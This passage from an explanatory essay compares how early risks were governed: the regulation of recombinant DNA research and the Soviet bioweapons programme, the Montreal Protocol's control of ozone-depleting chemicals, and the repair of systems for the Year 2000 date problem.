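Britain acted at about the same time as the United States but adopted broader rules. A government working party under the botanist Lord Ashby reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and recommended that the research continue with safeguards. In 1976 a second working party, under the microbiologist Sir Robert Williams, produced a code of practice and proposed a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. The group included scientists, trade unionists, employers and representatives of the public. In 1978 regulations under health and safety law required every laboratory to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation work, whoever paid for it.

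The British group also tried to calculate risk more directly than NIH, whose guidelines relied heavily on how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. Brenner devised the group's scheme, which multiplied three estimates: the chance that escaped bacteria would get into a person's body, the chance that the foreign gene would work there, and the chance that its product would do damage. Most of the numbers were guesses, but people using the scheme had to state which step they thought unlikely. Ford's advisers on swine flu never had to do that.

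In the summer of 1976, after Harvard announced plans for a P3 laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments within the city and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The council adopted these terms in an ordinance that also bound private companies, which the federal rules did not.

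Several bills in Congress would have closed that gap for the whole country. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have given regulation to an independent commission, so that NIH no longer both promoted and policed the research. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills, arguing that the new evidence of safety made them unnecessary, and none became law. *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright's history of the controversy, calls biomedical research an "affected industry" in this fight. The field acted much as the sceptics would expect of an industry facing early costs. But NIH did widen its advisory committee in 1979 to include more points of view.

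### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union sent a delegation to Asilomar while it was secretly building weapons with the same technology. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to build them between 1969 and 1971. One of its chief advocates was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he probably saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for it. He supposedly said the leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is unsure the quotation is genuine.

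The Soviet government signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but had no inspection system, and violated it for about twenty years. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation, provided cover for the weapons programme and cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first fifteen years, according to *Nuclear blindness*. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. The participant list partly supports him. Two of the five Soviet scientists on it came from the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov directed and which, according to a later director, was one of the institutes chosen to carry out the secret decrees.

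The comparison counts against the idea that autocracies look further ahead. Soviet leaders saw the importance of genetic engineering early and funded it for two decades without having to consult voters, but they used these advantages to create the hazard that others were trying to contain. Secrecy also prevented the kind of outside scrutiny that had changed the rules in Cambridge and London. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat.

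Besides regime type, another cause was Soviet suspicion of the United States, which persisted even though President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969 and journalists had watched the government destroy them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that a US disinformation campaign had falsely suggested that a secret American programme existed, and may have strengthened Soviet officials' belief in one. The evidence for Soviet motives comes largely from interviews with former weapons scientists, because the government documents remain classified.

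### How far it succeeded

Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of self-regulation, and AI researchers met there in 2017 to adopt a set of principles. The moratorium came before any harm, and it delayed the work of the researchers who observed it. It is harder to show that it prevented a disaster. Imperiale and Casadevall, who consider Asilomar a remarkable success, also say that people there greatly overstated the danger of monstrous microbes. If they are right, things would probably have turned out much the same without a moratorium, except that laboratories would have been less careful. The improvement in laboratory safety was still worth having. Before 1975 virologists handled viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth, and Grace reports that Berg regards physical precautions as one of the meeting's most important results.

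The moratorium was still a reasonable decision given the evidence in 1974. It delayed certain experiments by seven months, and scientists could reverse it at any time, so even a small chance of a new epidemic justified it. The guidelines were more burdensome, since they lasted for years and required expensive laboratories, but NIH loosened them as the estimated danger fell.

Critics object mainly to who made the rules. According to Yi, critics including Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, argue that the meeting treated a social and moral question as a technical one and left out people the technology would affect. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*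 (Cobb, 2025) reports that Brenner later said most participants read it and threw it away. A member of the group explained that having one left-winger among 150 scientists would have been "a set-up".

The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, said the technology was possibly the most potent one for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered organisms for military use. Berg replaced this with a sentence about experiments that should not be done "at all" with any containment then available. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not there, and Cobb found no sign that anyone had considered inviting him.

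The meeting also left out the financial stakes. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Berg found out a few weeks before the meeting but did not tell the participants. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) puts the patent's eventual income at about $255 million, and suggests that news of the application would probably have wrecked the meeting by making the scientists look eager to end the moratorium for profit.

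Defenders reply that a narrow agenda made agreement possible, because the participants had three and a half days and could barely agree on laboratory safety. *Pathogen Security* adds that guidelines are easier to update than laws, and credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. The organisers could also point to the existing treaty on weapons, and a paragraph from Asilomar would hardly have stopped a government prepared to break the treaty.

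This is a good defence of the moratorium but a weak defence of keeping the public out of the rule-making that followed. The lay people on the Cambridge board did not panic or ban the research. They endorsed nearly the same rules as the experts and applied them more widely. Michael Imperiale himself now thinks that researchers should not decide such matters alone. He told NPR, in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), that control was possible in 1975 because so few people did this kind of work, and that the tools are now cheap and widespread.

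### Later pauses

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a dangerous virus more transmissible or more deadly to learn how it might evolve. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted this pause in December 2017 and introduced a process for the health department to review proposed experiments. The department examined only a handful of projects in the following years.

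Reviewers could consider only the experiments that funding agencies sent them, and people could disagree about which experiments met the definition of dangerous. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Donald Trump instead ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement policy, and gave them 120 days. They missed the deadline. In the same order, Trump asked for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, which neither the 1976 guidelines nor the 2014 pause could cover.

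Scientists have also begun to restrain work on mirror life, at a much earlier stage. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be built from the mirror images of these molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells.

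About 300 people discussed the problem at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers invited social scientists, policymakers and activists as well as biologists, and the participants produced 27 separate statements, including one that rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. Cobb, who attended, argues that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality. Mirror life is still at that stage, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium and no company depends on one. But biologists cannot test a mirror bacterium as they tested recombinant *E. coli*, because they would first have to make the organism they want to prevent. They also have to decide where research should stop, because the chemistry used to make mirror-image proteins, which could be useful drugs, also brings a mirror cell closer.

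## Restricting a product worldwide: ozone-depleting chemicals

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 were few and were not yet selling anything, but the chemists who raised the alarm about CFCs that June faced an established industry. Companies in several countries were making close to a million tonnes of CFCs a year for spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. The gases were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere wherever they are released, so a country that gave them up alone would still lose ozone to everyone else's emissions.

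### How CFCs destroy ozone

Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks down a CFC molecule. It drifts for years until it is high in the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a more stable compound. Bromine, which comes from fire-extinguishing chemicals called halons, destroys ozone in the same way but even more efficiently.

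Ozone destruction is much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds back into reactive ones, and when sunlight returns in spring, most of the ozone at those heights disappears within weeks. The size of the hole therefore depends on the weather as well as the amount of chlorine. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the size of the 2026 hole, the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, to an unusually powerful vortex.

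In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, first warned of a slow thinning of ozone around the world. Nobody had predicted the Antarctic reactions then.

### From the warning to the treaty

In December 1974 Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use and were the easiest to give up, since pumps, roll-on deodorants and other propellant gases could replace them. Morris quotes Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, who described the choice as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk".

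Consumers acted against CFC sprays before most governments did. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues report in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that boycotts in North America and Scandinavia were so effective that manufacturers had replacements on sale before the bans took effect. US agencies proposed a federal ban in 1976 and issued the final rules in 1978, though Morris dates the ban to 1976. Sweden, Canada and Norway had also restricted CFC sprays by the early 1980s.

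The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, chose a weaker measure. In 1980 it capped its members' capacity to produce the two main CFCs and told them to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% from the 1976 level. European factories were running well below capacity, so companies could raise output for years without breaking the cap. Most of the cut in sprays had already happened by then.

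The spray bans delayed growth in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals by about a decade. Andersen and colleagues show that these emissions rose steadily until 1975 and were then stable until 1984. Sales for sprays kept falling, but the bans left producers free to promote other uses, such as cleaning electronic circuits with CFC-113, and these made up the loss. From 1985 emissions rose fast again.

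Meanwhile, the scientific case appeared to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered this estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the relevant reactions more accurately. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had proposed wider controls in 1980, dropped them under President Ronald Reagan. Alan Miller, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, told a Senate committee in 1981 that waiting ten years would be costly. His organisation later sued EPA under a 1977 law that required it to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to endanger the ozone layer, and the settlement committed the agency to a timetable for deciding whether to regulate.

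International talks began in 1981 and soon stalled because each side proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, and the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which commits its members to monitoring, research and data exchange but not to any cuts. They also agreed to keep negotiating.

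Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. This depletion became known as the ozone hole. On 16 September 1987, about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

### How early was it?

By 1987 scientists had measured the Antarctic ozone hole but not settled its cause. Some blamed chlorine. Others thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that solar activity was creating nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. Eighteen scientists investigated from McMurdo Station in Antarctica during the southern spring of 1986, but concluded only that chemistry involving man-made gases "probably plays an important role". Aircraft flying into the hole from Chile in August and September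 1987 took the decisive measurements, which showed that ozone fell sharply exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. The researchers announced this two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

The ozone hole had no known victims, but it was a focusing event and probably influenced the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that it played no formal part in them because nobody could yet explain it, and the diplomats worked from models of gradual worldwide loss. But satellite pictures of it had reached newspapers and voters, and governments that had failed to agree on any cuts in 1985 agreed two years later to halve production.

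The treaty came early for some harms and late for others. Most of the skin cancers and cataracts that extra ultraviolet light would have caused were decades away, but governments acted too late for the Antarctic. As Mégie's model showed, cuts beginning in 1978 would have prevented the hole, and by 1987 the gas that would deepen it through the 1990s was already in the air. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments can act before they are sure of a cause, but weaker evidence that they can act on theory alone. They did act on theory alone when they banned the sprays, but people hardly missed that product.

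### Cuts that members could tighten

The original treaty required only modest cuts. Industrialised countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They also had to freeze their use of three halons. EPA had calculated that stopping chlorine from building up further would take an immediate cut of about 85%, so chlorine would have kept building up even with full compliance.

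The ease of tightening the treaty rescued it. Members can change the timetable for a chemical already on the list by an "adjustment", which binds everyone automatically a few months later. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes most of the industrialised members and most of the developing ones. Adding a new chemical takes an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that 173 countries have ratified the 2016 amendment, against 197 for each of the earlier ones, so some members still have no obligations under it.

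Members used both powers quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They also extended the controls to other solvents, the pesticide methyl bromide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs and had replaced them in many uses.

Agreeing to be bound by adjustments is risky for a government, because a majority may later impose burdens it never accepted. In practice, members have always acted by consensus. They came close to voting in July 2026, over the membership of a committee, but did not.

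Expert panels supplied the reasons for each change. One assessed the state of the ozone layer and another the effects of ultraviolet light. The third, on technology and economics, was unusual because it recruited engineers from the companies that used the chemicals. It asked them what could replace CFCs in each use, and when. Chemical producers had an interest in exaggerating the difficulty, but circuit board makers used CFC-113 for cleaning and had no reason to prefer it to another method that worked. Electronics companies found they could use water-based cleaners or change the soldering process so that boards did not need cleaning, and some saved money. Where the engineers found no substitute, as with asthma inhalers, members granted temporary exemptions.

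The arrangement gave industry a privileged role, which raised a concern similar to the one critics had about Asilomar. The danger was limited because the panel's members came from competing companies and many countries, and because they judged only what was feasible, leaving governments to decide on the cuts.

### Trade limits and the decision to join

Any country that stayed out of the treaty could have kept making CFCs and selling them to the rest of the world. To prevent this, the treaty bars members from trading controlled chemicals with non-members that don't observe the same limits. It also restricts imports of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

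A simple example shows how these limits change the decision to join. Suppose that 100 countries each gain $1 million a year from trading CFCs and related goods with each of the other 99. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. Complying costs a country $20 million a year, and its own emissions are too small to affect the ozone above it noticeably. If *m* other countries have joined, then in millions of dollars a year

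gain from joining = *m* − 20

gain from staying out = 99 − *m*

Joining is better once *m* reaches 60.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $10 million | $69 million | Stay out |
| 59 | $39 million | $40 million | Stay out |
| 60 | $40 million | $39 million | Join |
| 90 | $70 million | $9 million | Join |

Without the trade limits, a country would keep all its trade whether or not it joined, and staying out would always leave it $20 million better off. With the limits, the last countries to join have the strongest reason to do so, but the first have a reason to hold back, because joining a small group cuts them off from most of the market. The drafters therefore delayed the treaty's entry into force until at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This meant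 no government had to bear the costs of membership in a group too small to work. Real countries also differ in size, and the United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for so much of the trade that their decisions to join mattered more than the number of members.

South Korea, which exported electronics and cars to members and joined in 1992, fits the example well. The threat was weaker against countries that could make CFCs for their own large markets, especially China and India.

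### The grace period and the fund

Developing countries had emitted little of the CFCs in the atmosphere, and people in many of them were just beginning to buy refrigerators. The treaty gave those that used little CFC ten extra years to comply, and in the meantime let them increase their consumption to 0.3 kilograms per person a year. China and India together had about two billion people in 1990, so their allowance was about 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world consumption when diplomats signed the treaty. A grace period without help to switch to substitutes could have cancelled much of the treaty's benefit.

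Even so, China and India would not join on those terms. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and that those countries' chemical companies would now profit from selling the substitutes. In London in 1990, members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "incremental costs" of complying. If a factory can make refrigerators with CFCs for $10 million, or with a substitute for $12 million, the fund covers the $2 million difference. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The first budget, for three years, was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

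In the example above, a fund that pays the whole $20 million lowers the threshold for joining from 60 countries to 50. It also helps enforce the rules, because a government that breaks them can lose its money. The Montreal Protocol's fund later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production. China ended nearly all of it in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

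The bargain continues with later chemicals, though donors watch the cost closely. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The United States and Australia objected that the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients could use. In November 2026 members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty for the UN.

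### What decided each government's position

The United States pressed hardest for cuts, although its president disliked regulation. One reason was the treaty's expected economic benefit. In 1988 the EPA published estimates of what the treaty would be worth to Americans up to 2165, in 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US makes the cuts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $1,342 billion |
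| Countries make them under the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

White House economists had concluded before the signing that the benefits would far outweigh the costs. On their figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone, which makes the ozone treaty an easier case than most international bargains. Almost all of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born. The economists assumed that without controls half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. That forecast and the value placed on each life are both open to dispute, but the benefits could have been 170 times smaller and still matched the costs.

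A 1997 Canadian government study estimated global costs and benefits up to 2060 and found a much less lopsided ratio. It estimated costs of $235 billion and benefits to crops, fisheries and materials of $459 billion. It listed health benefits separately, including about 330,000 fewer deaths from skin cancer. The ratio of about two to one still favours the treaty and is probably the better guide to what a cautious finance minister would have seen.

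Reagan's cabinet was divided. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed helped those who favored strong controls. Reagan, who had recently had skin cancers removed from his nose, approved a strong negotiating position in June 1987.

American industry had also changed its position. For a decade DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had fought controls, saying the science was unproven. In September 1986 a lobby group of American producers and users announced that it would accept an international limit on growth. American companies had already lost the spray market and expected more rules at home because of the lawsuit against EPA. A treaty would also bind their European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and substitutes, which cost more, might be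 more profitable if governments forced everyone to buy them.

Regulation and evidence seem to have caused DuPont to give up CFCs, though profit made the change bearable. Some writers conclude that DuPont engineered the treaty to sell its new products, but the timing counts against this. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, and as late as 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a large NASA-led review attributed the ozone hole to CFCs and found that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days after that review, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

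European governments had the same scientific evidence but reached a different conclusion. Britain, France and Italy had large producers that exported much of their output, and their home markets had not shrunk under a consumer boycott as large as the American one. Some officials suspected that the Americans had substitutes ready. West Germany, where environmentalists were strong, broke with the others and pushed for deep cuts. Britain changed sides only after the treaty, when Margaret Thatcher, a chemist by training, took up the cause and hosted an international conference on ozone in 1989.

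What each government wanted depended mainly on its income and the position of its chemical industry, not on its regime type. Both the countries that led and those that resisted most effectively were democracies. China, an autocracy, and India, a democracy, held out for the same thing and joined within two years of getting it. The Soviet Union signed in December 1987, after winning a clause that let it finish CFC factories already in its five-year plan. Democracy mattered more at the beginning, when American scientists, consumers and lawyers could force action against the wishes of companies and sometimes of the government.

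### Russia's missed deadline

In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours told the other members that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Russia's economy had collapsed, its factories could not afford to convert, and it could not draw on the fund because it was an industrialised country.

A treaty committee examines such cases and is meant to bring countries back into compliance. Members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and tied foreign aid to a schedule for closing factories. Russia shut its last CFC plants at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

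In the meantime, smuggling CFCs into the United States was profitable. Domestic production had ended and a tax made the remaining stock expensive, so CFCs from Russia and elsewhere sold for several times their cost. In Miami in the mid-1990s, they were reportedly the most valuable contraband after illegal drugs. A ban creates an incentive to smuggle wherever people still use old equipment that runs on the banned product, and tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs.

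In 2025, members stopped all trade in HCFCs with North Korea, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes as the first formal suspension of a country's trading rights in the treaty's history.

### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, so a country that cheats, or doesn't know what its factories are doing, can report zero. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check, because scientists know roughly how fast each gas breaks down and can calculate from its concentration how much the world must be emitting.

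In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which placed the source in the north, and air reaching Hawaii with extra CFC-11 also carried other pollutants typical of East Asia.

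The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers and found 18 companies that admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the wind, to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40–60% of the worldwide increase. They could not locate the rest, because few stations cover other parts of the world.

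Chinese officials at first questioned the scale of the problem, but they then inspected foam factories across the country, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in one year. If the higher emissions had continued, the ozone layer would have taken years longer to recover.

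Nobody has shown that the Chinese government had approved the production. Small factories were evading their own regulators, as smugglers had in Miami. But the Chinese authorities found out differently, when foreign scientists and a foreign organisation exposed the scheme after about five years. No Chinese newspaper or campaign group had done so. Once embarrassed, the government stopped the production faster than many democracies could have. Autocracy therefore seems to have delayed detection and perhaps sped up the remedy, though this is only one case.

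Detection also depended on luck, since the two Asian stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Members have known about the gaps in the network for years, but according to the Ozone Secretariat, they again failed to agree on new stations in November 2026, partly because they disagreed about how host countries would operate them. They still can't explain why measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, are higher than countries report.

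### The world avoided

Scientists estimate what the treaty achieved by modelling a "world avoided", in which nobody controls the chemicals. The best-known model is by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues (2009), who assumed that production would have grown by 3% a year. In their model the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The Antarctic hole lasts all year, and ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses in the 2050s. By 2060 the wavelengths that burn skin are more than twice as strong in summer sunlight at northern mid-latitudes.

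Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and his colleagues (2015) later modelled what the treaty had already achieved. They found that without it, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming. Andersen and colleagues cite estimates that it has avoided 0.1–0.2°C of warming so far and will have avoided 0.5–1.0°C by the middle of the century. Using another model, Paul Young of Lancaster University and his colleagues (2021) estimate that it will have avoided about 2.5°C by 2100. They attribute 0.85°C of this to carbon dioxide absorbed by plants that ultraviolet light would otherwise have damaged.

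The larger estimates all depend on the assumed growth rate. Production that grows by 3% a year is ten times as large after 78 years, the interval between the signing of the treaty and 2065. That rate was a fair extrapolation from the trend in the mid-1980s, but the models also assume that governments would not have reacted to the loss of two-thirds of the ozone layer, which is very unlikely. They would more likely have agreed on a treaty later. The harm from that delay would have been smaller than the models suggest, though still large because CFCs last so long. The estimates for the years up to 2013 are more reliable, because they require only that production kept growing for another quarter of a century.

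### Recovery so far

The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

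WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish an assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next edition has been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

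A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was one of the largest on record, covering 25 million square kilometres on average at the height of the season. NOAA's scientists still consider recovery on track. They estimate that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

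Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs, don't harm ozone but are potent greenhouse gases, and the treaty's members didn't agree on a schedule for reducing them until 2016. The treaty also exempts "feedstocks", ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that hardly any escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of feedstock production leaks, compared with 0.5% in their reference case, and that the total is growing. If the leaks continued at that rate, ozone at mid-latitudes would recover about seven years later. Members discussed feedstocks at their 2025 meeting but postponed a decision.

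## Repairing systems before a fixed date: the Year 2000 problem

Nobody could dispute the cause or the date of the Year 2000 problem, whereas scientists and companies argued for more than a decade about whether CFCs destroyed ozone. It was unclear how many computer systems had the defect and how much harm it would do. The faulty programs belonged to millions of separate owners, so a government could not deal with them by restricting a product. It could repair its own systems and try to get everyone else to repair theirs in time.

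### The defect and its repair

Computer storage was so expensive in the 1960s and 1970s that programmers saved space by storing 1966 as 66. Most of them assumed that someone would replace their programs before the century ended, but many organisations kept using them. A program that works out ages from two-digit years gives these results for a person born in 1935:

In 1999: 99 − 35 = 64

In 2000: 00 − 35 = −35

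A program that calculated a negative age might stop, refuse the person a pension or pass the error to another system. Programs that handled future dates failed before 2000. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) describes a computer that in 1996 rejected a batch of tinned corned beef with a use-by year of 00. It had calculated 96 − 00, which made the tins 96 years out of date.

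The most thorough repair was to store all four digits, so that the program calculates 2000 − 1935 = 65. To do this, programmers had to change every stored date and every program that read one. A cheaper repair left the data alone and gave the program a cut-off year. With a cut-off of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, so the calculation still gives 65. But the program misreads 2030, the final year of a thirty-year mortgage signed in 2000, as 1930. If two systems have different cut-offs, one can read 40 as 1940 and the other as 2040. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate's Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned of trouble as these cut-off years approach. It also noted that many organisations abroad had set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

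Embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations, were harder to deal with. Owners often didn't know whether a chip tracked the date, or what the equipment would do if the date was wrong. Most of the fear of power cuts and failing telephones came from these chips.

### The official method

Governments and large companies settled on much the same procedure. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes it in detail. An organisation first listed its systems. This was difficult because no US federal agency had a complete list before the Year 2000 work. It then ranked the systems by importance, since it could not repair everything in time. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, found more than 30,000 vulnerable systems but classed only about 1,700 as critical.

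Testing followed the repairs and often involved setting clocks forward and running a whole task from beginning to end. Running the whole task mattered because two systems that each worked alone could still fail together. The US Department of Defense traced the path of information through its computers during each main mission, then tested every system on that path together. Its inspector general and other internal auditors wrote more than 200 reports on the department's progress.

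Every important service was supposed to have a contingency plan, on the assumption that some repairs would fail. Staff used one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the US Department of Energy keeps track of nuclear material. After the date changed, one part of the software began to label files with a four-digit year, but the program that transferred them was written for two digits. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until programmers fixed the fault.

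The last step was to have people on duty when the date changed. The US government's Information Coordination Center had a staff of about 175 to 200, including officials senior enough to make decisions on the spot. The staff marked each sector, such as banking or electricity, as green, yellow or red. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put about 800 more people on duty, and emergency managers in all fifty states were also at work.

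### Getting everyone to take part

Bemer's warnings began in 1971, but most of the work took place between 1995 and 1999. This delay supports the sceptical view of democracy. Politicians became interested once the harm was only a few years away and likely to happen while they were in office. If organisations had used four-digit years in every new program from the 1980s, many older programs would have gone out of use before they could fail.

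Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996. A House subcommittee under Stephen Horn then gave federal agencies regular report cards, which the Department of Energy said got its senior managers' attention. The agencies reported that 21% of their critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% by December 1999. As late as January 1998, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, had no central repair programme and no schedule. It caught up after GAO criticised it and it set up a strong programme office.

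President Bill Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge. The council had little power over private companies, and there was too little time to write regulations, so it asked trade associations in about 25 sectors to organise the work with a federal agency. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen recalls inviting every state's Year 2000 coordinator to a meeting, knowing that governors who had not appointed one would quickly do so to avoid embarrassment.

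Companies would not tell each other what they had found about the Year 2000 problem, because their lawyers feared that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law and that customers would sue over any statement that turned out to be wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 gave limited protection to companies that shared information in good faith. It passed the House without objection, though trial lawyers usually oppose limits on liability. Telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller firms, and electricity companies held regional conferences on faults and fixes. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money that month, and in 1999 it passed a second law to discourage lawsuits over Year 2000 failures.

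Britain relied more on publicity. In September 1997 the government set up Action 2000, a publicly funded private company, because ministers thought businesses would trust it more than a government department or a firm selling repairs. Action 2000 asked organisations to sign a pledge to cooperate instead of suing each other, and more than 6,500 did. It also arranged for independent assessors to check essential services such as water and hospitals, and published the results in newspapers with colour ratings based on traffic lights. By the end of November 1999, all 25 sectors were rated blue, which meant no risk of serious disruption.

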